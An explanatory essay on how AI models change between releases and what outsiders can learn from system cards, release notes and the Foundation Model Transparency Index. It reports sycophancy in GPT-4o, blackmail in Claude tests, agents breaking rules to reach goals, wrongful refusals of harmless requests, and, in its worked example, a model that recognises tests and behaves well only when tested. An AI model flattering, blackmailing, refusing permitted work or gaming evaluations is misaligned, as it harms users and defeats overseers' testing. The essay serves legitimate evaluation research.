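# What outside researchers can know about changes between AI model releases

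## What changes between releases and what the public is told

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, change their models many times a year. Each version or update that a developer puts into use is a release, whether or not it gets a new name. Outside researchers test these models for accuracy, bias and safety. Their findings describe the model as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may have changed it several times before anyone reads the results.

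A snapshot is a fixed copy of a model's weights, either saved during training (engineers call this a checkpoint) or served to customers under a dated name. In practice, a release also includes other software around the weights, and the behaviour a user sees comes from the whole system. An outsider therefore can't rule out a change in behaviour just by establishing that the snapshot is the same.

### Where a change can enter

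Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The most visible fact about that data is its cutoff, the date of the latest material. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for each model, the cutoff of its training data and the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, these are July 2025 and January 2025. A developer can also train a model on newer data without renaming it. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

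Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then answers prompts, the developer's software scores the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI uses several of these scores, called reward signals, at once. They cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and more, and how much each one counts affects the result. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour by making one score count more, without changing any example answers. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Each involved new post-training, and often combined minor adjustments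 that staff had tested separately.

Other changes do not alter the weights. A developer can change the system prompt, the instructions and current information it puts before every conversation. OpenAI used a system prompt in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic periodically updates the prompt in its Claude apps, but according to its *System prompts*, these updates do not apply to the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to the model. A researcher testing Claude through the API may therefore be using the same weights as someone using the app, but with different instructions.

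The system prompt is one part of the harness, the software around a model, which also includes its tools, memory handling and default settings. An episode from early 2026 shows how much a default can matter. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and ChatGPT users can choose how long this thinking lasts. On 10 January OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two of the GPT-5.2 Thinking settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also reduced a third, Extended, by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. For those 25 days, anyone who tested the model on Extended got less thinking than the same setting had given in December.

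The last thing that can change is the serving software, which delivers the model to its users. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists three components: the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them, and the sampling logic that picks the next fragment of text from the model's predictions. All three can change while the weights stay fixed, and Anthropic acknowledges that updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Claude Platform release notes* that text from three existing models, whose names did not change, now carried a watermark, a hidden statistical mark of origin. The watermark might be missing from Claude Sonnet 4.6's text where a customer had changed the sampling settings, so it is presumably added during sampling.

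Sometimes it is unclear which layer changed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a fault in image encoding that had degraded the models' understanding of images. OpenAI's *Changelog* advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations, but did not state whether the fault was in the weights or in the software that feeds images to the models.

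Which of these things can change under the same name depends on the kind of name. All of them can change under a product name, such as GPT-4o in ChatGPT, or a moving alias, which is a label that always points to the newest version. OpenAI replaced the snapshot behind its alias "chat-latest" in June, August, October and November 2026. Far less can change under a pinned identifier. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, though the serving software can still change. Aliases and pinned identifiers can look alike. For example, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a single pinned snapshot.

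Releases with different names can share the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, and OpenAI's o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3.

### What the developers publish

The fullest public document is the system card, in which the developer reports on a model's tests, its safeguards and, in part, its training. Most of it covers the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, begins by saying that it describes evaluations from before deployment. The wording on training tends to be general. OpenAI's card for its reasoning model o1 attributed the pretraining data to public sources, partnerships and in-house datasets, without giving quantities. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* noted that a similar sentence about the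 later o3 left the exact methods of acquiring data unclear. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credited the model's better alignment (its conformity with what its developer intends) to improvements ranging from the make-up of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Readers can learn from this that both pretraining and reinforcement learning changed, but not how or by how much.

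Developers also amend the cards. Sometimes they attach an addendum for a later version, as Anthropic did when it added Claude 3.5 to the Claude 3 model card. In other cases they revise the text itself and keep a log of the changes. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on several figures and the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark, and revised its description of one set of safeguards. OpenAI made a more significant revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, when it clarified which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training and expanded on the limits of the results. Because the text can change after publication, citations to a system card should include its date.

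European Union law now requires a public summary of training content, but this may not help much in comparing releases. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its disclosures on the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra and to all later releases in the model's lifecycle.

For smaller updates the public gets release notes, short notices of what changed in a product or model. Those on GPT-4o from early 2025 vary in how informative they are. In the January note, one of the more informative, OpenAI reported the new cutoff date, better reading of images, gains on named mathematics and science benchmarks, and more emoji. Of these, only the cutoff date is a fact about how the model was trained. Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read blog, found that OpenAI had first announced the March update in a single post on Twitter. In the three-sentence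 note of 25 April, OpenAI wrote that it had improved the timing of saved memories and problem-solving in science and mathematics, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". In Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called these notes not very helpful. A week after the April note, OpenAI disclosed that the update had included a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and admitted that its notes had lacked enough information about the changes.

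Release notes can be thin because developers have trouble measuring and describing what changed, as well as because of secrecy. In August 2024 OpenAI told users that it would have liked to explain exactly how GPT-4o's answers now differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. It did say that its team was constantly "adding good data, removing bad data, and experimenting with new research methods". The notes can also omit a release altogether. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its model o4-mini after less than a week, because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. The notes include the withdrawal but have no entry for the deployment.

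Developers publish two other kinds of text that bear on behaviour, system prompts and behaviour specifications. Anthropic posts dated system prompts for its apps, but for current models it posts only the prompt that some chats use with web search turned off. A behaviour specification states how a developer wants its models to act. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. OpenAI announces revisions of the Model Spec alongside its model updates. In October 2025, it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. A specification is evidence of what the developer intends, but an outsider cannot tell from a revision alone whether OpenAI has already trained a model on the new text, or whether the training worked.

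### The o1 card and the model OpenAI released

A system card may also describe a different model snapshot from the one in use. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 with the *o1 System Card* (2024). In the card's first version, OpenAI gave only a general caution that the results concerned the whole o1 family and that figures for the production model might differ slightly with system updates, final parameters or the system prompt.

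Readers noticed that o1 did worse on some tests than the preview version OpenAI had released in September. An OpenAI employee explained on social media that the company had run those tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that pre-release safety tests should be run on the version that is released. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released version and had no substantive answer two days later.

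On 19 December OpenAI added a passage to the card explaining that it had tested two checkpoints, one near-final and one identical to the version released on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). It had run its ordinary safety tests, such as those for refusals and invented facts, on the released version. It had used the near-final checkpoint for external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke bad behaviour, and for its "preparedness" evaluations, which look for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. Between the two checkpoints, OpenAI had done further post-training on the same base model, which made it better at following formats and instructions. The company had "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable for these improvements".

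That judgement may well be right, but the passage gives no evidence for it, and the improvement may be relevant. The employee had cited poor instruction-following as a reason for the low scores. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, had estimated that about 70 per cent of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. A model that follows instructions better might well fail less often in this way.

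The passage also shows that an attentive reader can guess wrong about which model was tested. thezvi had supposed that the refusal tests were not run on the released o1 and that METR's tests probably were. According to OpenAI, the refusal tests did use the released model, and METR's did not, if they count as external red teaming. The passage was already partly out of date when it appeared. OpenAI noted that it had launched an improved o1 on 17 December, which the card did not cover. The next card in the series, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, has a similar list of checkpoints, again beginning with a near-final one.

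### That, what and which

An outsider may not know that something changed in a release, what the developer changed, or which change caused a given behaviour. The o4-mini snapshot is an example of the first, at least for anyone who relied on the release notes. Users knew about the April 2025 GPT-4o update from the start, but for a week they did not know about its new reward signal.

The developer normally knows what it changed. It has a training record, which is its internal account of the data, rewards, code and snapshots behind a release. The exceptions, such as the accidental cut in thinking time, are mistakes that a developer can find by checking its own settings.

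Attribution, or working out which change caused a behaviour, is harder, and developers cannot do it from the training record alone. The most direct method is ablation, in which the developer removes or reverses one change, keeps the rest fixed, and measures the difference. This may take an afternoon for a system prompt, but testing a change in training means training the model again. If an update combines ten changes, removing each in turn takes ten more training runs, and even these can miss an effect that arises only when several changes act together. Testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. Unsurprisingly, developers often stop short of this. When OpenAI explained why its April update had made GPT-4o flatter its users, it listed the main changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Its early assessment was that each "may have played a part".

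## Why judging an old finding depends on knowing the cause of a change

A list of changes that each "may have played a part" is of little use to someone who studied an earlier version of the model. Suppose a researcher found in March that a model gives worse medical advice when the question contains spelling mistakes, and by September the developer has released two updates. Whether her finding still applies depends on what caused the fault. It may have come from post-training examples that were all correctly spelt. In that case, the fault has probably gone if the developer has since added misspelt examples, but is probably still there if the updates only made the answers friendlier.

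A finding about an old model generally carries over to a new one if whatever caused the behaviour is still present and nothing new counteracts it. To apply this rule, a researcher needs to know what caused the behaviour and what the developer changed, but an outsider often knows neither.

She can run her March test again. If the new model passes, the developer may have taught it to handle misspelt text in general, or may have trained it on her published questions. The score would be the same either way, but only general training would give her reason to expect good answers to questions she has not tried.

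A finding's age doesn't show whether it still holds either. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns against discounting a result by a fixed amount for each day since the test, because a new model may hardly differ from the old one on one task and be far better on another. One of its examples is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent and GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent. The two evaluations used different prompts, tools and harnesses, so the 41.7-point gap doesn't measure the change in the model alone.

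### When a result can travel

Statisticians have a formal version of this problem. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when an experiment on one population justifies a conclusion about another. In their example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, they can take the effects measured in Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

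P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over all ages z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that the experimenter sets the treatment to x, and the asterisk marks New York.

Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and that z is instead proficiency in a language, which tends to go with age but does not itself affect the treatment or the outcome. If the two cities differ in proficiency only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If they differ because their populations differ in age, the result may need reweighting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so more data of the same kind will not show which formula is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that a justified transfer requires "knowledge of the mechanisms, or processes, through which population differences come about".

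They represent this knowledge in a causal diagram, marking every mechanism that may differ between the two populations. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means assuming it is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, nothing transfers. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states that no transfer can be justified in the extreme case, where nothing is known about how two populations are related.

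This theory was developed for populations of people, but an old and a new release pose the same problem. Someone with the training record could mark only the few mechanisms that the developer altered, while an outsider with a three-sentence release note has to mark nearly all of them. Outsiders are usually better off than this, because developers sometimes disclose that two releases share a base model or that only the system prompt changed, and each such disclosure lets the outsider remove some marks.

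### What a closed model hides

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) work out which conclusions a researcher can draw from a closed model, which turns input text into output text by a hidden procedure. They contrast it with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. They identify three obstacles to drawing conclusions from closed models.

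The versioning problem is that a conclusion about a named model assumes that the name still refers to the same model. Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since been retired, so nobody can repeat the work. A provider could reduce the problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available and giving trustworthy assurances of both, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did. Anthropic's pinned identifiers partly meet these conditions.

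The credit assignment problem is that an outsider can't tell how much of a product's behaviour comes from the language model and how much from the software around it. Attaching a calculator, for example, improves a product's arithmetic without improving the model. The problem exists within a single release, but it also makes changes between releases harder to explain, because an outsider will struggle to tell whether the developer retrained the model or rewrote the prompt.

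The information restriction problem is that text is a poor record of what the model computed. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, but the user of a closed model normally sees only the fragment that the software picked. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how close the second most likely answer came. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't solve this, because the figure it writes may not match the probabilities it computed. The restriction also affects comparisons between releases, because the answer can change after a small shift in probability or stay the same after a large one.

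Their conclusions vary with what the researcher wants to establish:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that something is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle, if versioning is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle, if versioning and credit assignment are solved | Yes |
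| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

Michaelov and colleagues accept that, if versioning were solved, researchers could evaluate and compare closed models as finished commercial products, though they would not learn why one does better than another. Michaelov and colleagues support their argument with earlier studies, but do not estimate how often conclusions drawn from closed models are wrong.

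Open weights do not reveal the cause of a change either. A researcher with two successive releases can measure how their behaviour differs and still not know what the developer did between them. Michaelov and colleagues point out that research on how training data affects behaviour often needs the data itself, or snapshots saved during training.

### Update opacity

Even a full account of what the developer did may leave the change unexplained. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this update opacity. It occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot say why, in general, the current version gives output y for input x when a previous version gave z. He builds on an older distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data led to a model's parameters, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why a given input leads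 to a given output. Hatherley treats update opacity as a kind of inference opacity that involves two versions.

Hatherley's main example is a diagnostic system in a hospital. A doctor enters a patient's details and gets one diagnosis. After an update, she enters the same details for a similar patient and gets a different one. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and she cannot examine why the two differ. Tools that explain a model's outputs don't help much, because they describe only the version she is using. Hatherley suggests that researchers develop explanations of the difference between versions, but expects these to be approximations too.

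Human experts also sometimes change their minds without explaining why, and clinical guidelines are revised for reasons many doctors never learn. Hatherley argues that model updates are different because a colleague can answer questions about the change, small updates can alter a model's answers more drastically, and a model may affect millions of decisions at once. The first point needs some adjustment for chatbots, which will also produce an explanation if asked. But that explanation is generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the actual cause.

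Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, adopt a less demanding standard. In their view, a user can "say why" without a complete causal account, as long as she understands enough about the change to act on it properly. She may fall short of that standard because nobody logged or preserved the information in usable form, because she can't access it, or because it is too technical or too long for her to use.

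Outside researchers may lack information because a company has not disclosed it or because the company does not have it either, and the two situations are easy to confuse. If OpenAI knows that it added a reward signal, it can tell outsiders. But if it has not run the ablations that would show which change made its model flatter users, it can only tell them that it is uncertain about the cause.

Ferrario and Hatherley also show why a better average score can be misleading. They imagine a system that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient or wait. The developer retrains it after the hospitals upgrade their scanners, and its overall accuracy rises slightly. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations for borderline cases switch more often. Doctors who had learned when to trust the system can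 no longer rely on that experience.

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail many cases the old version got right. Hatherley discusses a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 85. If all 15 of the new version's errors fell among the 80 cases the old version got right, the compatibility score would be 65/80, or about 0.81, and nearly one in five of the old successes would have become failures.

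Ferrario and Hatherley propose that providers measure a system in several respects when it is first deployed and again after each update, and notify users when the two sets of measurements differ by more than a threshold. The notice might state which recommendations had changed, for which patients, and why the provider updated the system. Doctors would mainly need to know how the behaviour had changed, but a researcher with an old finding would often find the reason for the update more useful.

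### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 90 per cent of runs of a published test, and its successor does so in none. Something similar happened with blackmail by Anthropic's Claude models. There are three possible explanations. The developer may have trained the successor on scenarios like those in the test (narrow training), or trained it in a way that improved its conduct generally (broad training). Or the successor may have learned to detect this kind of test and behave well when it does (test recognition).

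Each explanation predicts a score of zero on the old test, so the score gives no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose they start out equally likely, at 1/3 each. They differ in how likely the failure is to reappear in a fresh scenario: 0.6 under narrow training, 0.1 under broad training and 0.5 under test recognition. For someone who doesn't know the cause, the chance is the average:

(1/3 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.5) = 0.4

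If the developer credibly discloses the cause, the estimate becomes 0.6, 0.1 or 0.5, depending on which cause it was. Someone deciding whether to trust the model with sensitive work might well decide differently at 0.6 than at 0.1.

Suppose instead that the developer discloses nothing, and the researcher runs one held-out test, a scenario unlike anything the model was trained on. The model behaves well. This result is more likely under some explanations than others, so Bayes' rule shifts the weights. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of a clean result, then divide by the total, which is 0.6:

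| Explanation | Before the test | Chance of a clean result | Product | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.222 |
| Broad training | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Test recognition | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.278 |

The chance that the failure appears in the next fresh scenario is now:

(0.222 × 0.6) + (0.500 × 0.1) + (0.278 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

Passing one test therefore lowers the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.32. If the model had failed, the estimate would have risen to about 0.52. Even partial disclosure could lower the estimate slightly more than passing the test does. If the developer revealed only that it had used no scenarios like those in the test, that would rule out narrow training and lower the estimate from 0.4 to (0.1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.3.

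On these assumptions, outside researchers can largely make up for a lack of disclosure by running more tests. The estimate is about 0.19 after three clean results in different scenarios and about 0.10 after ten, which is almost what it would be if the developer had disclosed broad training.

The most important assumption is that a model which recognises tests fails as often in the researcher's new scenarios as in ordinary use. Suppose instead that it recognises most of her scenarios as tests too, and fails in only 10 per cent of them, but still fails half the time in ordinary use. One clean result then lowers the estimated failure rate in ordinary use to about 0.35. Ten clean results lower it to about 0.30, and more do not lower it further. Broad training and test recognition would now produce exactly the same results in the laboratory, so no number of these tests can distinguish them. As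 in the problem of the two cities, the same data fits two causes that call for different conclusions.

The example overstates how much disclosure would help, because it assumes that the developer knows the cause and that there is only one. In practice, a developer may have both trained on scenarios like the test and improved the training generally, without measuring how much each contributed. Researchers would also need a basis for the chances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, such as experiments on open models in which they vary the training themselves.

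### Why not simply retest?

If tests can eventually replace disclosure, at least in favourable conditions, perhaps researchers should test every release and ignore the causes of changes. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Sean Trott's review of a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel, discusses a puzzle that supports this view. Scientists test substances on rats to learn about people. To know that rats are a good guide, they would seem to need to know how the substance works in people, but then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. By the same reasoning, a researcher who can test the new release doesn't need her finding about the old one.

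A philosophical article that shares its main title with Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2022) goes further. It separates inferences that predict a result in a new setting from those that explain it, and argues that philosophers already have a satisfactory account of when predictive inferences are good. It concludes that Steel was wrong to require an escape from the circle for prediction.

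The objection succeeds for narrow claims about one product. A hospital that wants to know whether a model summarises its discharge letters correctly can check a sample of summaries, using its own prompt and a pinned version. It can use the error rate it finds, whatever the developer changed. Hatherley considers a similar argument and replies that a better model may still make doctors using it perform worse, because the updated model no longer behaves as they expect. That is a good reason to test the doctors and the model together rather than to stop relying on tests.

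Retesting is also a good way to discover that something has gone wrong. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, in which a model might break a rule to achieve a goal. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. It rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both more than sampling error would explain. A customer can act on these increases without knowing the cause. The paper suggests that a small model in another family, Qwen, may have gotten worse because intensive training for capability left less room for safety training, but it calls this an untested hypothesis.

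Even this has practical limits, because someone has to repeat the test after every change, including unannounced ones. A researcher who switches to a better test also needs the old model, or she can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counts biomedical papers published after the model they used was retired. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes an audit of AI providers that would check, among other things, whether the old and new versions are available together for a time and whether the provider repeats and republishes its safety evaluation after an update.

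The objection is much weaker for claims about scope, such as "this model no longer deceives its users". A test covers only the scenarios its designers thought of. To generalize beyond those, a researcher needs some reason to think the untested scenarios are like the tested ones, and knowing what caused the improvement often provides the best reason available.

Retesting also fails for rare behaviour. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 conversations. A researcher who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905), even if the developer has fixed nothing. She would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. Yet the fault would occur about 100 times a day in a product with a million daily conversations. If she knew that the developer had removed the training data responsible, she would have evidence of a fix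 that she could not get from any number of tests she could afford.

Much safety research on current models is meant to inform decisions about models that do not exist yet. Researchers cannot test those models, so they have to extrapolate. Steel's method for doing this, as Trott describes it, is to compare the two cases at the stages of a process where they are most likely to differ, without tracing the whole process in both. For example, aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the effect in mice. To decide which animal was the better guide to people, scientists compared how each species breaks the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not, so the rat was the better guide.

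A researcher could do something similar with AI releases if she knew which stages of training had changed. If a fault came from a reward signal, she would first want to know whether the next model was trained with the same signal. She wouldn't need the whole training record for that, but developers seldom publish that fact.

### Rates, mechanisms and possibilities

Undisclosed changes to a model weaken some old findings more than others. They least affect a demonstration that something is possible. If a recorded conversation shows a model deceiving a user, it still disproves the claim that such models never deceive, even after later updates. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for this purpose. But under their proposed checklist for authors, describing the model as deceptive is a general claim, so the author must show that the system is stable and that others can examine it.

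A rate, such as "fails in 12 per cent of cases", applies only to the version, harness and set of questions that produced it. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* emphasises that the rate remains true of the system the researcher tested. After an undisclosed change, however, it is only a rough guide to the current system. Researchers can often get a new rate by running the same questions again. The same paper suggests that findings about people, institutions and ways of working may stay informative for longer, though the model was still part of what the researchers studied.

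Findings about the mechanism behind a behaviour are the hardest to judge when the cause of a change is unknown. One example is the claim that a model flatters users because its training rewarded answers that users liked. Outside researchers can rarely establish this for a closed model. After an update, they also can't see whether the reward is still in use. They can't find out by testing for flattery again, because the developer may have kept the reward and suppressed the flattery with a line in the system prompt. The flattery may then return when someone edits the prompt. But when a developer does disclose a change, a well-established mechanism is the most useful kind of finding, because it specifies the conditions under which the behaviour should return. If a developer reveals that it has started rewarding answers that users like, researchers who know the mechanism have reason to check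 for flattery before anyone complains.

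## How much developers disclose, and why they withhold the rest

The most systematic evidence on what AI companies make public comes from a yearly audit by academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no criteria, called indicators, that it meets. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

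### How the Index works

Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, prepared reports that answered each indicator. The team used public sources to write reports for six others, among them Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The remaining ten declined or did not reply. One objected that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses.

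The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. Two team members independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power, methods and other resources that go into a model. These are the most useful for explaining a change between releases, but companies did worst on them, meeting an average of 9.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three.

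Five of the 34 indicators concern the properties of the training data: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether the developer describes it well enough for others to replicate it. Eight of the 13 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, met none of the five. Another 12 concern how companies acquire data. OpenAI met one and Anthropic met three. Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, though the press has reported on many licensing deals.

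No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it published results on, so an outsider can't rule out that a higher score comes from training on the test questions.

Only about half the companies described the stages of training and the aim of each stage, fewer than in earlier years. The scorers found no substantive information in OpenAI's answer on stages, which quoted its announcement that it had used far more computing power for reinforcement learning. They also gave OpenAI no point on whether it disclosed which abilities it had trained for in post-training. OpenAI had submitted a list of things o3 does well, such as coding and mathematics, but a model can be good at something its developer did not specifically train for.

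### Change logs and version numbers

Two indicators deal directly with changes between releases. A company earns the point for one of them by publishing a change log for its model, meaning a "version-by-version record of new features, fixes, or performance improvements". All 13 companies earned that point, even the two that scored 14 overall.

The indicator's scoring rule does not require a developer to state what it changed in training. In the OpenAI report that Stanford CRFM published, OpenAI cited its *Model Release Notes*, the page with the three-sentence note on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI had by then conceded that its notes on GPT-4o were too thin, but the scorers applied their rule correctly when they accepted the page. In the team's own example of a good entry, a company reports that it improved reasoning in technical fields and that its score on a mathematics test rose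 from 62 to 82 per cent. A researcher could not learn from such an entry whether the developer had added data, changed a reward signal or done something else.

The other indicator is "Is there a disclosed protocol for versioning and deprecation of the model?" To meet it, a company must explain how it labels, updates and retires versions and how it tells users. OpenAI earned the point by describing its aliases and dated snapshots and promising at least three months' notice before it removes a snapshot. Wan and colleagues name six companies without a disclosed protocol: Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The remaining seven are AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI and Writer. Amazon promised in 2024 to notify customers of new versions and give them time to move. In 2025 it replied that it did not publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models.

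A log without a versioning protocol is of limited use. Someone who tested a model last spring may find an entry that looks relevant but still not know whether her results predate the change.

### Has disclosure declined?

The best-known result of the 2025 Index is that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, or 40.69 before rounding. But the three editions differ in ways that make their averages hard to compare:

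| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | The team's search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies' own reports, 6 by the team |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the original indicators but had companies write their own reports, so comparing the new score of 58 with the earlier one is not entirely fair. Companies used these reports to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which means much of the improvement came from the audit itself.

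In 2025, the team made several indicators stricter. Before that, a company could earn a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do. Under the new rule, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for, and OpenAI did not earn that point.

The set of companies also changed. The four that joined in 2025 scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, and without them the average would have been about 49. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, nine companies appear in both editions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. On average, the nine lost five or six points. Most of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the stricter indicators account for part of the remaining loss.

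Scores also depend on whether companies take part. The share of companies that agreed to write reports when the team contacted them fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high as those that didn't, partly because they could include facts the team had no way of finding. A company that stops writing a report can therefore lose points without withdrawing anything from its public documents.

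The best evidence that disclosure has declined comes from individual companies that stopped sharing information they had shared before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. In 2025 neither company disclosed the equivalent information, and Meta stopped describing its training stages and their aims. These cases show that some companies became more secretive, but they are not enough to estimate the decline across the whole industry.

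Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also states that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before. It is probably restating the Foundation Model Transparency Index's result, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. In July 2026, the Transparency Index's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest.

### What an audit of documents can show

An audit can show that a public statement exists more reliably than it can show that none does. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched with an AI agent as well as a human team. On average per company, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that they had found on eight. The team combined the two searches and let the companies respond, which must have removed many errors, but a score of zero can still mean that nobody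 found the right page.

A point does not guarantee that a company's statement is true or complete, because the scorers judged what companies had written without inspecting training records. For some indicators, a company can earn the point by saying that a supplier holds the information and naming the supplier. For data sources, it only has to name the five largest of each type. That limit is sensible for an audit, but a small set of post-training examples might change a model's behaviour without being among the five largest sources of its type.

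The Index is also a poor guide to attribution because it describes one model at a time. If a company met all 34 resource indicators for two successive releases, a reader could compare the two reports and learn roughly how the data, computing power and training stages had changed, but not which change had caused a given behaviour.

Wan and colleagues did not audit system cards separately, but they note that model cards and technical reports generally omit basic facts such as the model's size and architecture. Cards are much more informative about changes in behaviour. In its card for o3, OpenAI compares o3 and o1 on the same safety tests. On one category of sexual content, o3 gave a safe answer 98 per cent of the time and o1 94 per cent. On harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, o3 did slightly worse, scoring 84 per cent to o1's 86. These figures show small changes in both directions,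 but not what OpenAI did to produce them.

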